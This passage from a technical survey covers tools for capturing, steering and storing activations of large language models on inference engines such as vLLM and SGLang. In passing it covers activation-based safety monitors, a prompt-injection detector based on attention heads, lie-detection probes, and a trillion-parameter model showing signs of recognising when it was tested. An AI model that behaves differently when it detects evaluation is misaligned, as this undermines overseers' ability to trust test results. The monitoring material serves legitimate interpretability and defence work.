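3. The kernel writes a 64-byte record of the tensor's location and length to a second ring buffer, which the CPU can read cheaply.
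4. A background thread on the CPU watches for new records and copies the tensors to main memory in batches while the model continues.
5. Other threads match each tensor with its entry in the queue, restore its shape, split it by request and can send it to a database.

Steps 2 and 3 don't involve Python, so a CUDA graph can include them. The ring buffer also limits how much GPU memory the captured data can use. On an 80 GB H100 GPU, a compiled Qwen3-14B with a 2 GB ring could process 116 requests at once, compared with 124 without DMI-Lib.

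If the GPU fills the ring faster than the CPU empties it, DMI-Lib by default waits for space, which slows the model but keeps all the data. Under the best-effort policy, it instead stops recording some requests. It either drops the newest, so that those closest to finishing remain complete, or keeps those that match a rule from the user. The CPU writes the list of requests to keep into memory that the copying kernel reads, so the choice can change between steps without a new CUDA graph. Users can also switch off individual HookPoints before the run, which removes their kernels from the graph.

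Dropping requests would leave a safety monitor with no activations for those requests, and might cause a probe's training data to underrepresent busy periods.

A HookPoint returns its input unchanged, so DMI-Lib can do the reading half of the Eiffel Tower task but not the zeroing half.

### What capture costs

The main test used an H100 GPU, Hugging Face's library and 500 sampled requests from collections of real chatbot conversations. Yu and colleagues put seven access points in every layer of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, which gave between 224 and 280 per model. Every tool had to move the values to main memory. The slowdowns compared with the same models without any capture were:

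| Method | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% | 3.6% |
| PyTorch hooks | 34.0–59.8% | 46.9% |
| NNsight | 54.1–71.2% | 62.3% |

The figures for hooks include two separate costs, because the hooks interrupt the optimised model and also make it wait for each copy to main memory. A smaller test on Qwen3-1.7B helps to separate them. It measured slowdowns for a prompt step with 64 texts of 128 tokens and for a later generation step:

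| Method | Prompt step | Generation step |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.36% | 5.05% |
| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks instead of its GPU buffers | 21.63% | 63.67% |
| Hugging Face's built-in output of hidden states | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

Hugging Face's option keeps computation close to its normal speed but makes the model wait for the transfer. Its large slowdown on the prompt step shows that waiting is the main problem when a step produces a lot of data. In the version with Python callbacks, over 94% of the slowdown came from computation, mostly because the model could no longer use CUDA graphs. Losing them matters more during generation, when each step is short. A researcher who collects activations only from prompts could therefore save a lot of time by transferring the data in the background, even with ordinary hooks.

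Yu and colleagues also tested DMI-Lib on a vLLM server with requests arriving at random times. At rates up to 16 requests per second, the time per generated token rose by less than 10%, for example from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested rates up to 256 requests per second but give no percentages for those above 16.

PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer, limits how fast DMI-Lib can transfer data. A PCIe 4.0 link with 16 lanes carries at most about 32 GB per second. At that rate, GPT-2's 600 MB of attention patterns for a 1,024-token text take at least 19 milliseconds to transfer, while a data-centre GPU can compute them in a few milliseconds.

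In a test that only processed prompts, Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 access points, including attention patterns from the slower attention code. The run took 575% to 726% longer with DMI-Lib than without capture, and 807% longer with PyTorch hooks. Larger ring buffers only delayed the slowdown. With a small set of access points, DMI-Lib's overhead was 13% to 32%. In another overload test, the best-effort policy, which drops some requests, reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%.

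### When observing a model changes its output

Although a HookPoint returns its input unchanged, Yu and colleagues found that adding one can slightly change the model's output. A fused kernel can pass an intermediate result to the next step in 32-bit precision. A HookPoint between the two steps forces the model to write the result to memory, usually in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 becomes 1, and the next step uses the rounded number.

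The team checked this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM by comparing the output with and without each type of access point. In bfloat16, capturing queries or keys changed the output, while capturing value vectors, attention outputs, MLP activations or logits left it identical to the last bit. In 32-bit precision, capturing queries and keys no longer changed the output, which supports rounding as the cause. Queries and keys probably behave differently from values because Qwen3 normalises and rotates only queries and keys after computing them, and the compiler can fuse these steps.

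The results don't show how large the changes are or what happens with many access points at once. Other models or compiler versions may also fuse different steps. A rounding difference will rarely matter to a probe, but it can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores, and the generated text may be different from then on. Researchers can check for this by running the same prompts with and without capture and comparing the logits.

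### Newer versions of the tools

Yu and colleagues tested versions of rival tools that have since been replaced, so the slowdowns they reported aren't a good basis for choosing between the current versions. nnsight has had new releases. The first version of vLLM Hook was many times slower than DMI-Lib on the vLLM server, but in November 2026 it was replaced by a version that captures values inside CUDA graphs by default.

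vLLM has also added its own way to save hidden states. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a post by DMI-Lib's developers, vLLM's documented method saves them only for prompt tokens. It stores 37 tensors per request for Qwen3-4B, while DMI-Lib makes about 438 captures in each forward pass. In ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, the developers compare the two on prompt processing with an A100 GPU, leaving out the cost of permanent storage. With 32 prompts at once, DMI-Lib reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 2.7% and vLLM's method by 41.7%. With a single prompt, the reductions were 14.0% and 20.4%, so DMI-Lib has much less of an advantage when a researcher studies one prompt at a time.

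DMI-Lib is still a research preview. The project's code page, ProjectDMX's *DMI*, lists support for Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and for experiments with GPT-2 models. vLLM users also have to turn off the engine's cache of compiled code, so it recompiles the model each time it starts.

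## Large models split across GPUs and served in mixed batches

At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 GB, so an inference engine has to split it across several 80 GB GPUs. A hook then runs separately on each GPU and may receive only part of an activation. The engine also processes many requests in one forward pass, so the tensor a hook receives can contain tokens from unrelated texts. To return the output of block 6 for a single prompt, a tool has to collect the parts from the right GPUs and find the rows that belong to that prompt.

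### What each GPU holds

Engines divide the work using four main methods, often several at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes all four, along with variants that divide long texts among GPUs.

| Method | What each GPU has | What a hook on one GPU gets |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole model | Complete activations, but only for that GPU's requests |
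| Pipeline parallelism | A group of consecutive layers | Complete activations, but only for those layers |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every large weight matrix | A slice, a partial sum or a complete copy, depending on the place in the layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each mixture-of-experts layer | Inside the experts, only the tokens that the router sent there |

vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends tensor parallelism among the GPUs of one machine and pipeline parallelism between machines. With two machines of eight GPUs each, every machine would hold half of the layers, and every GPU an eighth of each large matrix in those layers. Tensor parallelism needs fast connections because the GPUs exchange data several times per layer, whereas a pipeline passes activations on only once per group of layers.

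Pipeline parallelism changes little for a researcher who knows which GPU holds each layer. If two GPUs split GPT-2's 12 blocks evenly, the edit to block 0 in the Eiffel Tower task runs on the first GPU and the reading of block 6 runs on the second. On each GPU, vLLM replaces the missing layers with dummy modules, so a hook on the wrong GPU never runs and raises no error. An edit to block 8 that depends on a value from block 2 is harder, because the tool has to send that value to the second GPU before the edit runs.

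### A two-GPU example of tensor parallelism

Most tensor-parallel engines, including vLLM, follow a scheme that Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, developed at NVIDIA for training. The scheme splits an MLP's first matrix, A, by columns and its second, B, by rows. Here is a tiny MLP with two numbers per token and four neurons:

```
         GPU 0 | GPU 1
    A = [ 2  1 |  1  0 ]        B = [ 1  0 ]   GPU 0
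        [ 0  1 | -1  2 ]            [ 1  1 ]   GPU 0
                                    [ 5  1 ]   GPU 1
                                    [ 1 -1 ]   GPU 1
```

To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out normalisation and biases and uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input x = (1, 2), the two GPUs compute:

| Value | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
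| Input x | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| MLP activations, ReLU(xA) | (2, 3) | (0, 4) | (2, 3, 0, 4) |
| Product with B | (5, 3) | (4, −4) | (9, −1) |
| After the all-reduce | (9, −1) | (9, −1) | (9, −1) |
| Residual stream, x + MLP | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |

The all-reduce adds up the results from all GPUs and gives each GPU the total. A hook that runs before it gets a slice of the MLP activations or a partial sum of the MLP's output. After it, each GPU has the complete output and adds it to its own copy of the residual stream. Shoeybi and colleagues chose to repeat this addition and the normalisation on every GPU because that takes less time than computing the result once and sending it to the others.

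Splitting A by rows would give each GPU a partial sum for all four neurons, (2, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, −2, 4). The GPUs would have to add these before applying ReLU. If each applied ReLU first, the total would be (2, 3, 1, 4) instead of the correct (2, 3, 0, 4). The column split avoids this extra exchange, so the MLP needs only one all-reduce in the forward pass.

Attention works in a similar way. Each GPU computes some of the heads, and a second all-reduce follows the output projection. If two GPUs share GPT-2's 12 heads, GPU 0 has heads 0 to 5 and GPU 1 has heads 6 to 11. The hook in the section on PyTorch hooks switches off head 3 by zeroing columns 192 to 255. It would run on both GPUs, but on GPU 1 those columns belong to head 9, so it would switch off both heads and we would mistake their combined effect for that of head 3.

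When a model stores queries, keys and values in one joint tensor, each GPU's part contains those of its own heads, so joining the parts end to end doesn't restore the original order. A tool has to separate the queries, keys and values in each part first, then join each type across GPUs.

The scheme also divides the vocabulary, so each GPU computes about half of GPT-2's 50,257 logits, and only one GPU has the logit for " Paris". A logit lens therefore has to gather the logits from both GPUs before finding the highest.

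### Where an edit has to run

Each GPU has its own copy of the residual stream, so an edit has to change every copy. Suppose a hook sets the stream in the example to zero on GPU 0 only, and the next layer is another MLP with the same weights. GPU 0 contributes (0, 0) to the all-reduce, while GPU 1 contributes (47, 7), computed from the unedited values. Each GPU adds the total, (47, 7), to its own copy, which leaves (47, 7) on GPU 0 and (57, 8) on GPU 1. The correct result is (0, 0) with the edit and (88, 19) without it, so both GPUs hold wrong values, and nothing raises an error. The check from the first section would catch this, because after a partial edit to block 0 of GPT-2 the logits would differ between positions.

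If a hook adds a steering vector to the partial sum on each of eight GPUs before the all-reduce, the all-reduce adds up all eight copies, making the edit eight times as strong as intended. The hook must add the vector to only one partial sum. An edit to a single neuron must also be made on only one GPU, using that GPU's own numbering. If GPT-2's 3,072 neurons per layer are split evenly across two GPUs, neuron 2,000 is number 464 on the second GPU.

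vLLM has another peculiarity that affects edits even on a single GPU. A GPT-2 block returns the whole residual stream, but for many newer models a block returns two tensors that the next layer adds together. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models such as Qwen3-1.7B, notes that the full stream is the sum of the two, so its hook edits the sum. In vLLM's Llama code, the first tensor is the MLP's output and the second is the stream between attention and the MLP. Setting only the first to zero would remove one MLP's contribution and leave the rest of the stream in place. A steering vector should go into one of the two, since adding it to both would double it. On mixture-of-experts layers, *VERS* applies the edit after the layer has combined the experts' outputs.

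In some models, each GPU doesn't always have a complete copy of the vectors between layers. TML Inkling, for example, applies a small convolution to each channel (each entry of the vector) separately. Running it on full copies would repeat the same work on every GPU, so vLLM splits the channels across the GPUs for this step and gathers them afterwards. A hook placed there gets only a slice of each vector.

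### Tokens from many requests in one tensor

During generation, each forward pass produces only one new token per request, which leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. Engines therefore process many requests together. In a fixed batch, short answers must wait for the longest one to finish. Continuous batching, which *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) credits to the Orca system, adds new requests as soon as others finish.

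According to *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), the serving engine chooses a new batch for every forward pass. It mixes prompts in the prefill phase, where the model reads many tokens at once, with requests in the decode phase, where it generates one token at a time. All the tokens go into one flat tensor with a row for each token and no separate dimension for requests. A very long prompt would delay the next token for other requests, so vLLM can use chunked prefill, which splits the prompt into chunks and processes one per pass.

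In this example, a server has three requests and a limit of 16 tokens per pass (real limits are usually in the thousands). Request A is the 10-token Eiffel Tower prompt, B is a 12-token prompt, and C is already generating and will finish after the second pass.

| Pass | Request C | Request A | Request B | Start of each request, then the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 0 | Rows 1–10, whole prompt | Rows 11–15, tokens 0–4 | 0, 1, 11, 16 |
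| 2 | Row 0 | Row 1, first new token | Rows 2–8, tokens 5–11 | 0, 1, 2, 9 |
| 3 | Finished | Row 0, second new token | Row 1, first new token | 0, 1, 2 |

vLLM keeps the numbers in the last column in a tensor called `query_start_loc`. Together with the order of the requests and the number of tokens already processed for each, they identify every row:

position in the text = tokens already processed + row − first row of the request

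Row 7 is therefore position 6 of request A in the first pass and position 5 + 7 − 2 = 10 of request B in the second. In the third pass, row 7 belongs to no request, but it may still exist because CUDA graphs have fixed sizes and the engine fills unused rows with padding.

For a model whose blocks return a single tensor, a steering hook for mixed batches looks roughly like this:

```python
order, starts = ["C", "A", "B"], [0, 1, 11, 16]
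vectors = {"A": steering_vector}

def steer(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    for i, request in enumerate(order):
        if request in vectors:
            output[starts[i]:starts[i + 1]] += vectors[request]
    return output
```

The tool has to update `order` and `starts` before every pass. Hooks written for Hugging Face's three-dimensional tensors can run on the flat tensor but do something different. For example, `output[:, -1]` selects the last token of each text in Hugging Face's library, but in vLLM it selects the last of the 768 numbers for every token in the batch, including other users' tokens.

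Splitting a prompt into chunks can also cause mistakes. A probe that averages over request B's prompt has to add up the five rows from the first pass and the seven from the second, then divide by 12. Averaging the two chunk averages would give the tokens in the shorter chunk too much weight.

The boundaries between requests also change from pass to pass. In vLLM's *Model Runner V2*, the engine's newer core, the CPU prepares the next pass while the GPU is still working on the current one, so a tool that reads the boundaries at the wrong moment could assign activations to the wrong request.

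### Tokens that never run or run twice

When several prompts begin with the same text, vLLM can store the keys and values for that text and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. The model then skips the cached tokens, so hooks don't receive their activations. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that uses activations to detect attacks on a running model. It reads only the last token of the prompt, because vLLM always computes that one. A researcher who needs all the tokens can turn off prefix caching, though this makes vLLM somewhat slower.

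Prefix caching is more dangerous for interventions. In a steered run, the cached keys and values in later layers contain the effects of the steering. If an unsteered request with the same prompt reuses them, part of the intervention leaks into the control condition. If a steered request reuses the cache from an unsteered run, the intervention is weaker. The Eiffel Tower prompt is probably too short to be affected, because vLLM caches only full blocks of tokens, typically 16, but most real prompts are longer. Blum and colleagues say their system doesn't support different interventions on requests that share a cached prefix.

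Tokens can also pass through the model twice. According to vLLM's developer documentation, when memory runs short, vLLM interrupts a request and later resumes it as if it were new. It then recomputes the discarded keys and values, so a hook that appends every activation to a list would store duplicates. Saving each activation under its request and token position avoids this.

### Selecting rows without leaving the CUDA graph

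The `steer` hook above is Python code, so it can't run when the engine replays a CUDA graph. OrigaMI, which Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, selects the rows on the GPU instead. The researcher describes an intervention in a few lines that specify the layers, one of eight places within a layer, the calculation and an optional condition. A compiler inserts the required GPU kernels into the model before the engine records its graphs. Before each pass, OrigaMI fills a fixed buffer with one bit for every pair of request and intervention. The kernels use these bits to select which rows to change, so the same graph can steer one user's request without affecting another's.

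OrigaMI lets operators switch off an intervention in microseconds by disabling its kernels in the recorded graph. Restarting vLLM without the intervention took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. With tensor parallelism, OrigaMI enables or disables the kernels on every GPU so that the graphs stay identical.

The team tested nine interventions and probes on four models, using two A100 GPUs for most of the models and eight for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time between generated tokens by 1.2% over plain vLLM, compared with 154% for nnsight and 443% for TransformerLens. The nnsight and TransformerLens figures include the effect of the slower engines those libraries ran on, so they overstate how much steering itself slows generation.

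Larger additions slow generation more. An SAE on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. Their weights also take up memory that the engine would otherwise use to serve more requests. On Llama 3.1 70B, split across four GPUs, the SAEs occupied 11.5 GB on each GPU. Returning that memory to the engine while the SAEs were inactive raised the number of simultaneous requests from about 35 to 50.

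OrigaMI can also read attention weights without recomputing them. Its modified attention kernel saves only the weights above a threshold. The weights for one query sum to one, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves at most ten per query, however long the text is. On prompts of 16,000 tokens, this reduced throughput by 5.2%, while recomputing the scores reduced it by 19.9%. The saved weights don't help with methods that depend on many small weights. Someone also still has to place the access points by hand for each new model architecture.

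### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute released *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM, in April 2026. Its developers wanted to study the largest open models because other researchers had found behaviours in them that smaller models lacked. For example, Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, showed signs of recognising when it was being tested.

The plugin reads the residual stream after chosen layers and adds vectors to it. The user attaches both instructions to an individual request, so one batch can contain steered requests, requests with probes and ordinary ones. It handles a request in these steps:

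1. The plugin takes the instructions from the request's settings, installs PyTorch hooks if they aren't there yet and sends any steering vectors to every GPU.
2. During each pass, the hooks use `query_start_loc` and the list of request names to find the rows for each instruction.
3. Steering runs on all the GPUs that share a layer, while capture runs on only one of them, since their copies of the residual stream are identical.
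4. The plugin moves the captured values to main memory and compresses them without loss.
5. When the request finishes, it collects the values and cuts off any surplus, because vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens more than it needs.

For the Eiffel Tower task, the plugin can read block 6 directly but has no instruction for replacing a value with zeros. A workaround is to read block 0 first and then add the negative of each vector at its position. If `x` contains the ten saved vectors, the two requests carry roughly these settings:

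```python
from vllm_lens import SteeringVector

read = {"output_residual_stream": [0, 6]}
zero = {"apply_steering_vectors": [
    SteeringVector(activations=-x[i], layer_indices=[0], scale=1.0,
                   norm_match=False, position_indices=[i])
    for i in range(10)]}
```

This works only if the second run reproduces the saved values exactly. A different mix of requests can change the rounding and leave a small remainder, which the next normalisation step would enlarge. Comparing the logits at different positions would reveal the problem.

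The plugin supports tensor, pipeline, expert and data parallelism, including models spread over several machines. It doesn't give access to attention patterns, single heads or MLP activations, so users who need these have to edit its source code.

The developers compared its speed with other tools on the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B. Each tool generated answers to 1,000 prompts from the Alpaca dataset and saved the residual stream at one layer for all tokens. For the tools built on Hugging Face's library, they started with a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory.

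| Compared with | Result for vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's library with hooks | 8.1 times faster |
| nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 times faster |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times faster |
| Plain vLLM without capture | About 20% slower |

Most of the advantage over Hugging Face's library comes from vLLM itself. Judging by the figures, nnsight 0.6.3 was also slower on vLLM than plain hooks were on Hugging Face's library, so its overhead outweighed vLLM's speed gain. The developers ran the tests on the cluster they had tuned their plugin for, which may have favoured it. On the other hand, the task gave every prompt the same treatment, whereas the plugin is meant for batches that mix treatments.

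nnsight's developers were already working on the problem. In a provisional test on one GPU, their new version matched vLLM-Lens, although it was 1.9 times slower on four GPUs with tensor parallelism. The factor of 10.6 therefore describes an old version.

A second test measured how long three lie-detection probes took to run on 371 role-play conversations. The cluster had four H100 GPUs in each machine.

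| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

The test included no other tools. On several machines, nnsight ran out of memory when given more than about 100 conversations, even with small models. Still, based on the measured times, someone with access to 16 H100s can evaluate a probe on a trillion-parameter model in less than five minutes. Renting or reserving those GPUs is a larger obstacle than the software.

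### vLLM Hook

IBM's vLLM Hook covers more kinds of activation. According to Ko and colleagues, version 1 has three components called workers: one captures hidden states, one captures queries and keys, and one steers the model. A configuration file specifies the layers, heads and token positions. Separate programs called analyzers turn the captured values into a score. Users can change steering settings, such as the vector and its strength, for each request.

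Detecting prompt injection uses both the worker and the analyzer. The example configuration for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 lists 41 attention heads in layers 6 to 19 and limits the saved queries to the last token's. The worker saves that query and the keys. The analyzer then recomputes the 41 heads' attention weights and calculates the developer instruction's share of the total attention to the instruction and the user's text. A low share suggests that the user's text has diverted the model from the instruction. Tensor parallelism splits the 41 heads across GPUs, so the worker has to determine which heads each GPU holds before it can save the right ones.

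The workers capture values inside CUDA graphs by copying them into buffers they allocate in advance for each layer. The plugin also accepts ordinary forward hooks, but these run only with CUDA graphs switched off, so a researcher who needs a value the three workers don't cover loses much of the speed. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown during generation as small but give no figures. They describe only tensor parallelism, so it is unclear whether the plugin works on models that need several machines.

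IBM's *vLLM Hook* plugin lets users return captured values directly to the program or store them in shared memory or in files on disk. The project's code page recommends saving only the last token's values when that is enough, because the delay then doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. In the page's comparison with vLLM's own method for extracting hidden states, the two returned numerically equivalent values, but vLLM's method has to load an additional draft model, which leaves less memory for requests.

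### nnsight on vLLM

vLLM-Lens and vLLM Hook offer fixed lists of operations. nnsight lets researchers write their own Python code for the modules of vLLM's model. Its version 0.5.13 rebuilt this feature and added tensor parallelism. The editing half of the Eiffel Tower task looks roughly like this on two GPUs:

```python
import torch
from nnsight.modeling.vllm import VLLM

if __name__ == "__main__":
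    model = VLLM("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True,
                 tensor_parallel_size=2)
    with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
        h0 = model.transformer.h[0].output
        model.transformer.h[0].output = torch.zeros_like(h0)
        block6 = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
```

The condition in the third line is needed because vLLM starts a separate process for each GPU, and each process may load the script again. The module names and output formats come from vLLM's code. In vLLM's Llama code, a block returns two tensors, so an edit that works with nnsight on Hugging Face's library may change only one of them.

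Researchers should also check the shapes of values inside a layer, because a tensor may be only one GPU's slice. When GPT-2 is split across two GPUs, the complete MLP activation tensor has 3,072 columns and each GPU's slice has 1,536.

nnsight's flexible interface runs researchers' Python code between the model's steps, which makes CUDA graphs harder to use than with a fixed operation. In April 2026, its vLLM version also lacked pipeline parallelism and support for the newest models, and vLLM-Lens's developers found its interventions hard to debug. nnsight is still the most convenient of these tools for a new kind of experiment on a model that fits in one machine, because researchers don't have to write a worker or edit a plugin first.

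### A logit lens on four GPUs

In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) built a system for one researcher running one prompt at a time. It uses Hugging Face's models with DeepSpeed, which provides tensor parallelism, on four 48 GB A6000 GPUs. Wrappers around chosen layers expose the outputs of attention, the MLP and the whole block.

The system saves time and memory for the logit lens by postponing its most expensive step. During generation, it stores only the newest token's vector at each layer. After the last token, it converts all the stored vectors to vocabulary scores together and keeps the few highest-scoring words. For 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector, this takes

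1,500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.97 GB

for each type of output. Storing a score for each of the model's roughly 128,000 vocabulary entries would take about 31 GB.

The system took 20 seconds to generate and analyse 500 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 833 seconds for the team's version of an earlier tool, LogitLens4LLMs, which the paper reports as a 41-fold speed-up. The older method runs the model again for every layer, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of saving activations from all layers in a single pass, which ordinary hooks and TransformerLens also do.

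The system steers a model by adding a vector to the attention output of a layer. In tests with multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, strengthening the vector at layer 35 of the 70B model steadily changed the answers, while steering at layer 25 had little effect.

Other parts of the paper make its numbers hard to trust. The caption of one throughput table still includes the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results". The steering results list layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The abstract gives a speed of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but no average in the tables exceeds 28.5. The method itself is sound and easy to reproduce, so a team interested in it should measure the speed on its own hardware.

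For the prompt, the system records only the last token's activations, so it can't show where in a question the model picks up a fact. The team tested only dense models, not mixtures of experts, and didn't combine requests from several users.

### Why inference engines give no gradients

Attribution methods need a backward pass to compute gradients, which inference engines normally can't do. nnsight's documentation shows gradients only for models that run in Hugging Face's library.

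First, serving engines switch off PyTorch's recording of operations, since serving a model never needs it. Switching it back on wouldn't be enough to compute gradients, because many of the engines' fused kernels have no backward version, and some overwrite tensors that a backward pass would need.

Memory is another obstacle to computing gradients. After loading the weights, an engine reserves most of the remaining memory for keys and values, which leaves little room for the intermediate values that a backward pass needs. During generation, the cache also holds the keys and values of earlier tokens without any record of how the model computed them. Backpropagation could pass through the layers for the newest token but would stop at the cache, so the gradient would omit every effect of the prompt that passes through attention.

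Computing gradients under tensor parallelism requires a communication step that inference engines don't have. In the two-GPU example, the first number of the MLP's output is 9. Its gradient with respect to x is (3, 1) through the neurons on GPU 0 and (0, 2) through those on GPU 1. The correct gradient is their sum, (3, 3), so the GPUs need another all-reduce during the backward pass. Shoeybi and colleagues included this step because they were training models. Inference engines can omit it because they only run models forward, so a tool that simply turned gradients on in one would get a different, incomplete answer on each GPU.

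A researcher can still estimate the effect of one particular direction v with two forward passes, by adding a small multiple ε of v to the activation in one pass and subtracting it in the other:

[f(h + εv) − f(h − εv)] / 2ε

Here f is the output of interest, such as the logit for " Paris", and h is the activation. In 16-bit precision, ε has to be large enough for the change to exceed the rounding error. The method suits a handful of steering vectors, but the full gradient for one 768-number vector would take 1,536 forward passes, compared with one backward pass in Hugging Face's library or in a training framework that supports tensor parallelism.

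## Storing activations from billions of tokens

An inference engine can run billions of tokens through a large model in one night. Researchers who want to train an SAE on the activations have to store them or use them immediately. A few gigabytes of text produce terabytes of vectors, so researchers have to decide which ones to save and how to move them without slowing the model.

### How much data a model produces

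For the residual stream, and any other tensor with a fixed number of entries per token, the size is

bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and a width of 768. The model card *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168 for Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model. The table uses two bytes per number. Its last two columns show how many tokens per second a PCIe 4.0 link (32 GB per second) and a disk that writes 1 GB per second could each handle.

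| Residual stream | Bytes per token | 3 billion tokens | PCIe limit (tokens per second) | Disk limit (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, one block | 1,536 | 4.6 TB | 20.8 million | 651,000 |
| GPT-2 small, all 12 blocks | 18,432 | 55 TB | 1.7 million | 54,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | 14,336 | 43 TB | 2.2 million | 70,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, all 61 layers | 874,496 | 2,620 TB | 37,000 | 1,100 |

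The disk is nearly always the tighter limit. A single hard drive writes roughly 0.2 GB per second, and a fast solid-state drive writes several GB per second. Speeds on shared storage vary a lot. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) read activations from a cloud provider's network drive at 0.06 to 0.84 GB per second.

*Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that activations from one layer take 4,096 times as much storage as the text, at 8 KB per token compared with 2 bytes. But Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and two bytes can represent only 65,536 different token IDs. With four-byte IDs, the activations take 2,048 times as much storage as the text.

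Small models can also overload a disk, because the data per token grows with the model's width, while the computation grows roughly with the square of the width. By a rough count, GPT-2 small produces five times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Harvesting from a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes how the interpretability company collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. Its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference engine similar to vLLM, and made two choices that kept the changes small.

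They captured activations only during prefill. An SAE for a reasoning model should be trained on the model's own reasoning, but the model can write its answers first and then process each prompt and answer together as one long prompt. Generating the answers takes extra time, but capturing activations afterward avoids the slow token-by-token phase. The team left out CUDA graphs because they mainly speed up that phase. Yu and colleagues found a related advantage of prefill when they tested DMI-Lib. Transfers caused 29.1% of its overhead on a prompt step and 67.1% on a generation step, because a long prompt step leaves more time to copy data in the background.

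The engineers also captured the residual stream just after the layer added its MLP output. At this point all eight GPUs have the same complete vectors, so the tool doesn't have to assemble them from slices.

The vectors then reach the disk in three stages, much as in DMI-Lib. The GPU first copies them to a staging buffer. A CPU thread then moves them to pinned memory, a part of main memory that the GPU can transfer to directly. Finally, another thread splits the batch into its original texts, compresses the vectors and writes them to disk.

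Most of Goodfire's figures agree with the formula:

| Figure | Goodfire | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Size on disk | About 33 TB compressed | 43 TB before compression, at two bytes per number |
| Time on ten nodes, at 14,000 tokens per second each | Six hours | 5.95 hours |
| Time at 100 tokens per second | Over a year | 347 days |
| Simpler approach on the same ten nodes | Closer to a week | A week means about 500 tokens per second per node |

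The new pipeline is 140 times faster than one of the two slower baselines and 28 times faster than the other. Goodfire doesn't report SGLang's speed without capture, so we can't tell how much capturing activations slows the engine.

At 14,000 tokens per second, one node produces 0.2 GB of activations per second for a single layer. This is less than 1% of what a PCIe 4.0 link can carry, so bandwidth was not the main obstacle. The pipeline's main benefit is that the model can keep running during each transfer. Saving all 61 layers at the same speed would require 12.2 GB per second on every node and 2.6 petabytes of storage.

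Goodfire trained an SAE on the harvested activations and used its features to steer the model while it was reasoning. The post shows examples of this steering but no measurements of how reliably it works.

### Tying each vector to its token

A stored vector is of little use for interpretation without the text it came from. To find out what an SAE feature responds to, a researcher looks up the tokens where it was most active. The engine mixes texts within a batch and splits long ones across batches, so the writing thread has to match each row to its source token.

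Goodfire's activation writer calculates positions as in the vLLM example in the previous section and labels each piece with its sequence, token offset and chunk number. Some SGLang fields, such as `seq_lens`, mean different things in prefill and decode, so code that is correct for prompts can mislabel generated tokens. Anyone copying the design should also switch off prefix caching.

When a program shuffles the vectors, each vector's labels have to move with it. An eight-byte text number and a four-byte position add less than 0.1% to the size of a Kimi K2 Thinking vector. To test the labels, a researcher can run a few texts through the model again and compare the new activations with the stored vectors. A shift of one token is easy to detect. When Yeung compared activations with a copy of themselves shifted by one position, the correlation fell from 1 to between 0.15 and 0.38.

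### Saving fewer vectors or only a summary

The easiest way to save space is to store fewer layers or positions. Storing one of Kimi K2 Thinking's 61 layers takes 1/61 of the space needed for all of them, and a probe that reads only the last token of each 1,000-token text needs a thousandth of the vectors. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) left out padding and the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text when they built *Gemma Scope*, a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

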